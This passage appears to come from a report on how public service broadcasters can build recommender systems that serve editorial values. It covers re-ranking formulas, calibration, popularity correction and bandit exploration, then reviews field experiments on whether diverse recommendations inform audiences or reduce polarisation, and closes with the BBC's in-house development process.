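Displays were also spread more evenly across sections. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for a perfectly even distribution to nearly 1 for a very uneven one, fell from 0.650 to 0.615. Yet the section on Oslo, the paper's home city, dropped from third to eighth place by number of displays. Politics, previously ninth, fell out of the top ten, while football entered it. The debate section rose from eighth to sixth. Editors may have covered politics in the slots they filled by hand, and a change in rank can reflect a small change in numbers. Still, a team that looked only at the Gini index would have missed a shift that matters to a newspaper whose stated aim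 is to strengthen democracy. Aftenposten put the new ranking into regular use after the test.

### How much engagement is public value worth?

Aftenposten's formula is a weighted score, the most common method of re-ranking. If an item has scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the team gives them weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, then:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

With only two scores, one weight is enough. Call it λ:

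score = (1 − λ) × predicted engagement + λ × public value

Suppose a documentary scores 0.4 for predicted engagement and 0.9 for public value, and a quiz show scores 0.9 and 0.2.

| λ | Documentary | Quiz show | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Quiz show |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Quiz show |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | Quiz show |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Documentary |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Documentary |

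The quiz leads by 0.5 on engagement, and the documentary leads by 0.7 on public value. The documentary therefore ranks first when 0.7λ > 0.5(1 − λ), or when λ is above 0.5 ÷ 1.2 (about 0.42).

At λ = 0.5, the broadcaster would give up a point of predicted engagement for a point of public value, and at 0.4 it would give up only two thirds of a point. An A/B test can measure how much each setting reduces viewing, but no data can show whether the gain in public value justifies the reduction. That is an editorial decision, even if a developer makes it by leaving λ at a code library's default value. The broadcaster can show editors real pages at several settings, with the measured effects, and let them choose. They may well want a higher λ for the news page than for a row of comedies.

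The choice of λ is meaningful only if the two scales are comparable. Suppose an engineer replaces the engagement scores with raw click probabilities, which are 0.04 for the documentary and 0.09 for the quiz. The documentary now overtakes the quiz once λ exceeds about 0.07 (0.05 ÷ 0.75). At λ = 0.2, the documentary therefore replaces the quiz in first place, although nobody has changed the editorial policy. Putting both scores on a 0 to 1 scale is not always enough, because a score that hardly varies between programmes has little influence on the ranking. NPO's narrow range of public value ratings illustrated this problem.

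Re-ranking is popular partly because it is easy to adjust. A commercial system described in *Wednesday Poster Session*, from RecSys, the field's main conference, lets operators change the re-ranking weights while it runs, without retraining any model. The team also uses Pareto analysis to discard any setting that another matches or beats on every goal, and people choose among the rest.

A weighted score also lets strength on one scale make up for weakness on the other. At λ = 0.4, a programme with perfect predicted engagement and no public value scores 0.60, while one with 0.55 on engagement and 0.65 on public value scores 0.59. If the broadcaster thinks some items should never appear in a row, whatever their appeal, it also needs a rule that excludes them.

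### The Financieele Dagblad's test

An early field test of this method took place at Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, describe how developers, data scientists and journalists there picked two editorial values that seemed important and feasible: providing fresh news and surprising readers. The team tested only the first, which it called dynamism, because it was easier to compute. Freshness could be calculated for one article at a time, whereas diversity depends on the other articles in the list, and computing that live would have slowed the page down.

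The formula was:

score = λ × predicted interest + (1 − λ) × recency

Here λ is the weight of the prediction, the reverse of its role in the documentary example, and the team set it to 0.5. From 25 November to 4 December 2019, the team randomly assigned 1,108 long-standing readers, all volunteers, to the ordinary ranking or the new one.

The score for dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980, and the lists became slightly more varied and less predictable. Accuracy, measured by NDCG, changed from 0.547 to 0.534 in one part of the site, from 0.537 to 0.557 in another and from 0.498 to 0.474 in a third. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the newspaper could promote an editorial value without losing accuracy. But with so few readers over ten days, the test could have missed a modest loss. The dynamism scores also measure the recommended lists, not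 what people read, so they are weak evidence for the claim that the change steered readers.

The recency formula shows how hard it is to keep two scales comparable:

recency = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + hours from the start of the test to publication))

With natural logarithms, an article published one hour into the test scores 0.41, and one published 24 hours in scores 0.76. But articles published 216 and 240 hours in score 0.843 and 0.846. Although recency still had a weight of 0.5 on the last day, a full day's difference in age changed the combined score by only about 0.001, so recency had almost no effect on the order.

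### Re-ranking the list as a whole

The formulas so far score each item separately, so they could fill a row with ten excellent documentaries about glaciers. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998, takes the rest of the list into account. It builds the list one item at a time, and each time adds the candidate with the highest value of:

(1 − β) × predicted engagement − β × similarity to the most similar item already in the list

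Suppose β is 0.3 and a quiz show already has first place. A second quiz has predicted engagement of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so its value is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325. A history documentary with predicted engagement of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 has a value of 0.39, so it gets second place.

This is simple and fast, and it reliably prevents repetition. But the formula rewards any difference, so a horoscope could score as well as the documentary. Intra-list distance has the same limitation.

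Calibrated recommendation adds a target. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed it in 2018 as a way to match a user's past mix of genres, but a broadcaster can use a mix based on its remit instead. In a simplified form, the software looks for the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × average predicted engagement − λ × divergence between the target mix and the list's mix

Suppose a row has four places and the target is half entertainment and half information. The best entertainment programmes have predicted engagement of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best information programmes have 0.6 and 0.5. The table uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as RADio does, without the square root.

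| Row | Average engagement | Divergence | Value at λ = 0.3 | Value at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 entertainment | 0.800 | 0.311 | 0.467 | 0.022 |
| 3 entertainment, 1 information | 0.775 | 0.049 | **0.528** | 0.198 |
| 2 of each | 0.700 | 0 | 0.490 | **0.210** |

When λ is 0.3, the software adds one information programme but falls short of the target, which it reaches only when λ is above about 0.61. Real catalogues offer too many combinations to compare (there are over 17 trillion ways to choose ten programmes from 100), so the software usually builds the list step by step and may miss the best list.

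The right target may also depend on the situation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Spotify that learns which mix of content types suits each context. Engagement with the home page rose, particularly for under-represented types such as podcasts. Calibration here helped both the neglected content and the business, though the system learned its targets from users' behaviour rather than from a remit.

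Calibration controls only the features in the target. If the target requires information programmes to fill half the row, the software will still choose those with the highest predicted engagement, which may be about celebrities.

### Correcting for popularity

Re-ranking reorders items after the model has made its predictions. If those predictions come from clicks that mostly reflect what the page displayed prominently, it may be better to correct the data. Inverse propensity scoring does this by dividing each click by the probability that the user saw the item.

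Suppose 1,000 people visit a page. A drama at the top gets 80 clicks, and 80% of visitors see it. A documentary near the bottom gets 15 clicks, but only 10% of visitors scroll that far. Dividing each programme's clicks by the share of visitors who saw it corrects for position. This gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 for the drama and 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150 for the documentary, so the documentary may be more appealing.

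The documentary may also have been lucky. Each of its clicks now counts as ten, including accidental taps. The typical random error is about 39 clicks for the documentary (√15 ÷ 0.1) and 11 for the drama, so a lead of 50 is not firm evidence. Developers often cap the multiplier, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves part of the bias. The method also cannot help a programme that nobody saw, because there are no clicks to multiply. The team also has to know the probabilities, which is easiest if it has varied positions at random.

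Commercial services correct for several such distortions. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) found that correcting for position at the fashion retailer Zalando spread visibility more evenly across the range, although such corrections don't always bring a detectable short-term gain in relevance. A team that judged one only by the next week's clicks might abandon it too soon. At Google, Ren, Ary and colleagues (2026) correct for familiarity in video recommendations. Their software estimates how familiar each user is with an item and adjusts the predicted rating so that familiar content dominates the final list less. Because the adjustment comes after the ranking model, it works with any model.

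All these methods are meant to estimate more accurately what people would choose. If most viewers really prefer quizzes, a perfect correction will still put quizzes first. Popularity correction suits a broadcaster whose good programmes lack exposure, but it doesn't replace a decision about public value.

### A new training objective

A deeper change is to train the model towards a different goal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recommenders with Values*, BBC staff ask what the corporation's algorithms should optimise instead of click-through rate and time spent. One option is to replace clicks with another label, such as whether the viewer finished the programme or called it worthwhile in a survey. Another is to keep the label but count some examples more heavily. If each play counts as 1 plus the programme's public value, a play of the documentary counts as 1.9 and a play of the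 quiz as 1.2, so training gives more weight to predicting who would watch the documentary.

ZDF changed the objective of its Next Video model without needing public value scores. The model, SASRec, is a neural network that predicts a viewer's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. In training, the software compares the programme the viewer watched next with some they did not. If it picks the unwatched programmes evenly from the whole catalogue, popular programmes often appear as the watched choice but rarely as an unwatched one, so the model learns to overrate them. ZDF changed how the software picked unwatched programmes and how it penalised errors. According to *Enhancing Recommendation Quality of the SASRec Model by Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2024), the new version reduced popularity bias and increased clicks and viewing.

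With this approach, the model itself learns whom a neglected programme might suit, so a later step doesn't have to rearrange a list of hits. But the values become harder to see and change. With re-ranking, an editor who wants more election coverage by Friday can ask for a higher λ, whereas changing the training objective means retraining and testing the model again. Errors in the value scores also spread through everything the model learns. If a team adds public value to both training and re-ranking, it counts that value twice and λ no longer has a clear meaning.

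### Exploration at ZDF

Exploration means deliberately recommending items whose appeal is still uncertain, in order to find out. It is a common answer to the cold-start problem, and bandits like the New York Times's are one way to do it. Thompson sampling is among the simplest kinds:

1. For each item, keep a range of plausible click rates. An item with 50 clicks from 1,000 displays probably has a true rate of 4% to 7%. One with a single click from 20 displays could have a rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%.
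2. For each visit, draw one rate at random from each item's range.
3. Display the item with the highest draw.
4. Record whether the user clicked, and update that item's range.

A new item has a wide range of plausible response rates, so a random draw from that range is sometimes high enough to put the item on the page. If people ignore it, the range narrows around a low rate and the item appears less often. A contextual bandit keeps separate estimates for different situations, such as kinds of user or times of day.

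Grün describes two places where ZDF tried bandit algorithms. One was the "Newly available" row, which editors at ZDFinfo, its factual channel, had previously filled by hand. ZDF hoped that exploration would also improve its public-value measures, so it compared the bandit with editors' picks on clicks, coverage and variety of topics.

The other was the "stage", the large display at the top of the front page, where editors fill some positions and a contextual bandit fills others. The bandit chooses items based on the user's audience segment, not their individual history. The aim was variety for new users and serendipity for known ones. The automated positions displayed 150 different items a day, a wide range for such a prominent spot, and drew many clicks. But that figure covers all users together and does not show what kinds of programme the items were or how many any one viewer saw.

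Interest in the method has continued. In March 2025 ZDF replaced its media library with a streaming portal that combines three television channels and includes personalised recommendations (Jakob, 2025, *ZDF-Streaming-Portal*). The same month, the EBU held an event about work on bandits at the broadcasters NRK (Norway), VRT (Flanders) and ZDF (Germany), where ZDF presented Kiltz's *Contextual multi-armed bandits* (2025).

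Exploration means that some users get poor recommendations. It also leaves the recommender's goal unchanged. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced a contextual bandit for news at Yahoo, with the stated goal of maximising total clicks. A bandit with that goal shows a dull but important report to enough users to estimate its click rate, then drops it, perhaps within the hour. A broadcaster can include public value in the reward, or guarantee important items a minimum number of displays however few clicks they get.

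### Weights and user needs at RTS

A single λ stays the same from Tuesday morning to Saturday night. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a tool, built at the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS, whose weights depend on the situation. It suggests films to the staff who fill television slots, and they make the final choice. It gives each film five scores, for expected audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and how soon the rights expire. A bandit learns from the staff's choices how much each score should count for a given channel, day and time.

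The researchers replayed 75 past decisions in four important slots and had each method suggest ten films. They counted how often the suggestions included the film staff had chosen, and how often at least one film met the written criteria for the slot, such as family viewing on Saturday.

| Method | Suggested the film that staff chose | Suggested at least one suitable film |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on the situation | 14 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
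| Fixed weights set with staff | 15 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Expected audience only | 2 of 75 | 61 of 75 |

Ranking by audience alone almost never found the staff's choice, which is good evidence that staff weigh other things too. The case for learned weights is weaker, because their lead over fixed weights comes from five decisions, on a test so lenient that even ranking by audience alone usually passed.

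Learning the weights still leaves an editorial decision to make. In three of the four slots, the learned weights favoured variety and films whose rights were about to expire more than the fixed weights did, while the fixed weights favoured novelty in all four. Maëtz and colleagues write that the choice between learned and fixed weights "reflects organisational priorities". Weights learned from past choices will also reproduce past habits, including any that the broadcaster wants to break.

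A 2023 case study, also at RTS, started from users' needs. It modelled why people use a service, for example to follow civic affairs or fill a gap in their knowledge, rather than only how they behave on it. It produced three scenarios for nudging users, based on clusters of needs and on community detection, which finds groups whose members are densely linked. In the study, the scenarios' legitimacy depended on whether they fit the broadcaster's duties, guided people ethically and involved the public in the design to limit wider risks.

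For example, a recommender might offer an explainer to someone who has read six short updates on a referendum, where an engagement-based ranking would offer a seventh update. The choice then has a reason that an editor can discuss and a user can reject. But people can click on the same item for different reasons. One person opens a report on a flood to check the road to work, and another to understand climate policy. To tell them apart, the broadcaster has to ask people or infer their motives, and a profile of motives is more intrusive than a list of programmes.

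### How a target can be met without helping anyone

All these methods need a target, and software will often meet it by changing the ranking as little as possible. Suppose a broadcaster requires information programmes to fill 20% of a page, or four of its 20 places. A ranking that otherwise maximises clicks will put all four at the bottom. If attention falls in proportion to 1 ÷ position, those four places get only 6% of it. The weekly report will show that the page met its target, even though few people saw the programmes.

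Weighting each place by the chance that people see it closes that gap. The same four programmes, in places 3, 8, 13 and 18, then get about 16% of attention. People may still see a programme and not play it. Making plays the target would bring back ranking by engagement, so it is better to report together how often users saw an information programme, opened it and watched most of it. If a documentary spends a week near the top and almost nobody opens it, editors might change its title or picture before anyone changes λ.

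Coverage is also easy to satisfy. At Aftenposten, over 98% of displayed articles got at least one click during the test, with or without personalisation.

A row can also gain clicks at the expense of other rows. *Controlled Personalization* describes a 2010 test at Google News in which a new method raised clicks on recommended articles by 30%, while the click-through rate of the whole home page stayed the same. The recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other parts of the page. A broadcaster that promotes culture in one row should therefore check whether people watch more cultural programmes across the whole service.

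Staff can game targets too. The same study recommends regular monitoring so that journalists don't chase short-term gains in the metrics. If the recommender ranks culture higher, for instance, a desk may label its celebrity interviews as culture, and the share of culture will rise without any new programmes.

Measures that don't feed into the ranking are harder to game in this way. AI4Media (2023), a European research network, lists suggestions from a workshop with media organisations, including judging a recommender by what it should not show and by how well it serves minority groups. A team could keep one such measure out of the ranking formula and staff performance targets, and have editors read a random sample of real pages each month. If the official score keeps rising but the editors see no improvement, the target probably needs changing.

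## Testing whether audiences benefit

If a broadcaster moves an explainer on pension reform from the bottom of its home page to the top, more people will see it and more will probably open it, but they may not understand pensions any better. A team that wants to know whether its audience benefits has to test four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | How to test it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What the page shows people | Log every item that reached the screen, with its position | Counting items that nobody scrolled down to |
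| What people open | Compare clicks, plays and time spent between randomly assigned groups | Treating a click as a complete viewing |
| What people learn | Ask both groups the same factual questions, ideally again some weeks later | Asking people how well informed they feel |
| What people think or do afterwards | Survey attitudes before and after, and check behaviour where possible | Asking only at the end |

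A short A/B test on clicks covers the first two rows at most. Click logs don't record knowledge or opinions, and people can learn without clicking. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) note in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that many newsletter readers read only the headlines. Opinions and habits may also take months to change.

Measuring the last two outcomes also takes many more people. In an invented example, the explainer's new position raises the share of users who open it from 4% to 6%, and opening it raises a person's chance of answering a question about the reform correctly by 20 percentage points. The share of the whole group answering correctly then rises by only 0.4 percentage points (0.02 × 20). The team would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the extra clicks. For the same chance of detecting the extra correct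 answers, it would need about 245,000 per group, if roughly half of all users get the question right.

A fair comparison includes everyone assigned to each version, because those who opened the explainer were probably more interested in pensions to begin with. A longer test makes the effect easier to detect. If two months of explainers raise the share of people who open at least one from 20% to 50%, the score rises by 6 points, and about 1,100 people per group are enough.

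Evidence on what people open is fairly encouraging. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports a test with more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. Users read about as much from lists with varied viewpoints as from lists chosen only for relevance. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, compared three ways of diversifying a large live news recommender and found that diversification raised click-through rates. Far fewer experiments have measured the third and fourth outcomes.

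### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built a smartphone app that collected articles from six Swiss news outlets and hid their sources. They labelled each article by the politics of the people who read and liked it, so an article popular with conservatives counted as conservative regardless of its content.

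For five weeks, a news app showed 88 people the newest articles first, 35 people articles matching their own politics, and 28 people a selection from across the political spectrum. The diverse selection led people to read articles further from their own politics. The average distance between a reader's political score and those of the articles they read was 0.43 in the diverse group, 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.21 in the matched group. The groups used the app for similar lengths of time and found the news about equally useful. They also rated the app's diversity similarly, so people apparently did not notice the difference.

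In the final survey, the groups did not differ in political participation or in how knowledgeable they considered themselves, but the diverse group agreed more strongly with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views." Heitz and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations may reduce polarisation, especially among conservatives.

Their statistical model gives more mixed results. It estimates that among the most conservative users, tolerance was 1.4 points higher on a five-point scale in the diverse group than in the chronological group. The difference disappears just to the liberal side of the middle of the political scale (1.443 ÷ 2.567 ≈ 0.56), and among the most liberal users, tolerance was an estimated 1.1 points lower in the diverse group. That group had 28 people, so the estimates for either extreme are very uncertain, but the model doesn't support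 a general rise in tolerance.

The survey also asked about tolerance only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers kept only 151 of their 265 recruits, and nearly all of those 151 had used the app for at least three hours. Assuming all the recruits were assigned in the planned proportions, about 66% of the matched group stayed in the study but only 53% of the diverse group. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if the diverse lists drove away a few intolerant people, those who remained would look more tolerant even though nobody had changed their mind.

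### Small parties in a state election

A second study, reported in the University of Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News*, tested knowledge and voting more directly. Researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of a news app, which they used for the four weeks before the state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, on 9 October 2022. Software identified the parties mentioned in each article. One version ranked news as published (65 people), and the other prioritized news about small parties (78 people). The second version was the team's attempt to build a recommender for the deliberative model of democracy.

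People in the second group saw more news about small parties and read more about them, including the Greens and the Liberals. The groups differed in their knowledge of the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences, as Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023) report in *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*. The full paper, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023), links exposure to small parties with knowing more about their candidates. It also reports that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes to its issues. But readers chose how intensively to read, so existing differences between them could explain that finding despite the random assignment.

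The groups also differed in how many people voted for the Social Democrats. Lischka and colleagues conclude that the recommender did not cause this difference, because a person's group did not predict their vote once the analysis controlled for party preferences, news use and knowledge. But people stated their preferences after the experiment, and the recommender could have changed both those preferences and how much news people used. If it did, controlling for them would hide part of its effect. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that such a recommender can teach people something about small parties, and weak evidence that it does not affect how they vote.

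### Writing style, minority voices and position

Two RADio metrics, activation and alternative voices, are based on the idea that emotional language and minority voices affect citizens. In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 715 people. Participants used a test news app to browse articles about a proposed Dutch law on transgender people, then voted on the law. The researchers varied how activating the language was (low or high) and how many alternative voices appeared (few, some or many), giving six groups.

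The researchers measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups and political participation. The effects were very small at best once the analysis controlled for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes. Extreme versions may have made users less satisfied. In *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, Bruns (2024) reports from a conference talk by Mattis that positive and negative effects may have cancelled out, and that diversification may have made the articles seem worse.

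This was a single session on one issue, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year of slightly more varied news. But it is evidence against turning both settings to the maximum, which a team might do if it took the critical model's high targets literally.

The same lead researcher had more success with changing where articles appeared. *Nudges for News Recommenders* (Mattis, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-day test of a news app with people in the UK. Placing environmental articles prominently, with visual highlighting, increased how often people chose them, how long they read and how much they remembered. Using software to rewrite the articles in simpler language had no significant effect. Neither change made users less satisfied. The simpler-language result is discouraging for broadcasters that hope to reach more people by offering each story at several levels of difficulty,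 though the test covered only one topic and lasted one week.

Mattis (2025), whose dissertation *Nudging News Engagement* includes both experiments, describes such effects as relatively small, giving the example of people being 1.5 times as likely to click on a promoted article. That is the same ratio as in the pension example.

Prominence may also help some articles more than others. In a preregistered experiment, *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure* found that large articles at the top of a page tended to attract more readers when the content matched the reader's views. A broadcaster that wants people to read opposing arguments may therefore gain less from a top position than one promoting articles its audience already agrees with.

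### Hostile posts on X

The strongest evidence that re-ranking can change how people feel comes from a social network. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans recruited in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four.

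One experiment moved the hostile posts far down the feed, and a parallel one added more of them. Each had its own randomly assigned control group with an unaltered feed. The treatment lasted seven days, after three days without changes. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party, and their emotions while using the feed, from 0 to 100. The table shows differences from each experiment's control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

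| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, in a survey the day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth, in questions within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in questions within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

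Two experiments with opposite treatments and opposite results are more convincing than either would be alone. But each interval for the final survey nearly reaches zero, so the true effects could be very small, and the changes in emotion had disappeared by then. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years' growth in hostility between supporters of the two American parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but that growth lasted, and the study measured people's feelings only a day after the treatment ended.

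They also suggest that such a ranking would reduce a platform's engagement only slightly, because no difference in use was statistically significant. The study was too small to establish this. People who saw fewer hostile posts shared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, sharing fell by more than a third, which a company would not consider small.

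### From a social feed to a broadcaster's catalogue

The experiment's method would work well on a broadcaster's own service. The broadcaster could randomly assign logged-in users to different rankings, put an occasional question on the page, and survey the same people before and after. It would not need a browser extension, because it controls the ranking.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to a broadcaster. Before the treatment, hostile posts made up nearly 11% of what participants saw, or about 17 of their 158 posts a day. The researchers also excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. A broadcaster has approved everything in its catalogue, and many of its viewers play only a few programmes a day, so there may be hardly any comparable material to move down.

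Viewers would need some of what remains. A bitter parliamentary debate might express several of the eight attitudes, but a broadcaster that ranked it far down for that reason could fail in its duty to report politics impartially. Broadcasters also mostly want to promote certain material, such as cultural or explanatory programmes, and an experiment on hostile posts cannot show how that would affect viewers. An hour-long documentary might or might not affect a viewer more than dozens of posts.

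### What a live research platform makes possible

Researchers outside a broadcaster or platform have usually had to build an app and recruit people for each study, as Heitz and colleagues did. POPROX, a platform funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives them an existing audience. Since January 2025 it has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles. Subscribers have agreed to take part in research, so a research team can compare its own recommender with others among people who already read the newsletter. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes such experiments as part user study and part A/B test.

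POPROX is especially useful for measuring the same subscribers before, during and after a change, because it sends them a short survey every week. The surveys cover perceptions, experience and needs over four weeks and personal characteristics in the fifth.

Higley and colleagues found surprisingly little help in three decades of research on news recommendation when building their system. They wanted new subscribers to be able to say which topics interested them, a common feature of commercial services, but found no papers on news recommenders that used this information. Some published models learn a separate set of numbers for each article, which doesn't work when every day's articles are new. The team chose NRMS, which uses only headlines and was trained on Microsoft's dataset. They also found few usable results on how to combine a "Top News" section chosen by editors with a personalised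 "For You" section.

The largest gap in research on benefits concerns time. Higley and colleagues know of little or no published research on how people's experience of a recommender develops, how long a change takes to have an effect, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. A broadcaster testing learning or attitudes therefore has to guess how long to run the test.

POPROX cannot yet measure well whether readers benefit, because very few subscribers answer its weekly surveys. The team is considering offering incentives. Clicks take no extra effort from readers, so even a platform designed to look beyond them collects far more evidence about what people open than about what they learn. Volunteers who read an American news agency's newsletter may also differ from a public broadcaster's audience.

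### What small effects mean

The small or undetected effects in these experiments could mean that exposure hardly matters, but they could also mean that the treatments were too weak or the measures too coarse. A good first check is how small an effect each study could have detected. The table gives the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two groups would find 80% of the time, assuming equal groups for the last two rows.

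| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss app: diverse and chronological | 28 and 88 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| Lower Saxony: small parties first and as published | 78 and 65 | 0.47 |
| Dutch law: high and low activating language | about 357 each | 0.21 |
| X: fewer hostile posts and unaltered feed | about 363 each | 0.21 |

A simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The Swiss and German studies could have missed effects several times that size. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only large differences count as significant. Surveying people beforehand, as Piccardi and colleagues did, makes a test more sensitive.

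If weak treatments explain the small effects, stronger or longer ones should do more. Some evidence supports this. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their political opinions. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* (Scimex, 2026) reports a sample of 4,965 and says the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found that switching off the algorithm had no political effect. If an algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off, such experiments can miss them, and a broadcaster would learn more by testing a feature on new users than by removing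 it from people who have used it for years.

But the hostile-post experiments don't show a simple relation between dose and effect. A 91% cut and a 23% increase changed people's warmth by about the same amount. The intervals are wide enough that there could be a real difference, so the best test would be to assign people to three or four strengths of the same treatment.

Coarse measures could also explain why broad attitudes and participation changed little. The clearest gains were in specific knowledge, such as facts about small parties' candidates or the content of environmental articles. The surveys may have asked about attitudes too crudely, as the Swiss study's single statement on tolerance suggests. But the same pattern would appear if a few weeks of news can teach people facts but rarely change their convictions. To separate these explanations, a study could ask several questions about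 the issue it promoted as well as general ones. It should also check for opposite effects in different groups, since these can average out to zero.

Mattis suggests that small effects may compound over time. The size of the total depends on how quickly each effect fades. If each week's news adds half a point to a knowledge score and people keep half their accumulated gain from one week to the next, the total levels off at one point (0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If they keep 90%, it levels off at five points. None of these experiments measured how much people keep, so the possibility of compounding is a reason to run longer studies, but a broadcaster can't yet count it as a benefit.

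### A fair offer, whatever the effects

Some defenders of public service media would say that much of this testing misses the point. A broadcaster gives small parties airtime because those parties and their voters are entitled to a hearing, even if no one changes their vote as a result. Similarly, a public library doesn't have to prove that its poetry books improve the people who read them. On this view, a recommender should offer people a fair selection because they are owed one, and they are free to decide what to do with it.

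The argument is a good one for duties about provision, which include many public-service duties. The BBC, for example, has to make news easy to discover, and an audit can check whether it does. The argument also protects valuable material from unreasonable tests, such as a requirement to demonstrate a quiz show's effect on democracy.

The fair-offer view doesn't cover every reason people give for diverse recommendations. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020), a manifesto from researchers, describes diversity as a means to realising democratic values, and it takes evidence to show whether a means works. A broadcaster that says its recommender makes people better informed or more tolerant should be able to show it. German broadcasters can't rely on that view alone, because their treaty lists the effect on opinion-forming among the criteria for judging them.

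Diverse output also has to reach people, and *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences* notes that scholars no longer assume such output gives them a varied media diet. So even a broadcaster that accepts the fair-offer view needs to measure what people see, and should find out why they ignore diverse output.

A broadcaster should also check for harm. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people more content from the other political side reduced polarisation in one earlier field experiment and increased it in another. If a broadcaster found that its row of opposing views made viewers more hostile, it would still have a duty to show them those views, but it could choose calmer programmes or present them differently.

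## Keeping control in-house, with suppliers and on outside platforms

If a broadcaster finds that its row of recommendations showing opposing views makes people more hostile, it can fix the row only if it controls the ranking. It can change any part of software it wrote itself, but only what the contract allows in software it bought. On YouTube or TikTok, it can change its own videos and not much else.

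### From first meeting to launch at the BBC

The BBC builds its recommenders in-house. According to a 2023 description by its staff, data scientists and editors share the work with product managers, who decide what a digital service should do for its users.

1. All three groups meet at the start and keep meeting. Editors and data scientists log editorial problems, business rules and how the software implements them.
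2. Data scientists try several methods, mostly on past data, and check how accurate each one is and how much of the catalogue it covers.
3. The groups choose a method together with staff from the service that will use it, such as iPlayer. They may have to decide whether higher accuracy is worth lower coverage.
4. Editors may audit the content, checking how much there is, how broad it is and how well its labels describe it. They also compile a list of items meant to strain the recommender, such as those on political, legal or distressing subjects.
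5. A prototype makes recommendations from sample content. Editors rate them in an internal web tool and add comments. Data scientists adjust the model and the rules, and the editors rate the results again, until the scores reach a threshold.
6. Editors and product managers monitor the output before the public sees it. The recommender must stay above a quality threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.
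7. The groups agree a release plan.

Requiring several good weeks in a row makes it harder for a recommender to pass by luck. A borderline recommender with a 50% chance of passing each week would pass four independent weeks in a row only one time in 16. The rule also delays some good recommenders, since one with a 90% chance each week would fail the four-week test about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Real weeks aren't independent, because the same editors judge the same model, so both borderline and good recommenders would probably pass the four-week test more often than in these calculations.

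Once its recommenders were live, the BBC judged them by a different standard, which in 2023 was still click-through rate. Its own staff called this measure naive, noting that it covers only a single session and may favour programmes people already know about. They were working on better measures but expected this to take a long time.

A version of the recommender must meet the editors' threshold to launch, but scoring above it brings no further advantage. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 out of 5. Version A scores 3.6 with editors and has a click-through rate of 4.0%, while version B scores 4.5 and has a rate of 3.8%. Both may launch, but a live test judged on clicks will keep A. After several such rounds, the recommender's editorial score could settle just above the minimum. Reporting the editors' score beside the click-through rate in every live test would at least make the trade-off visible.

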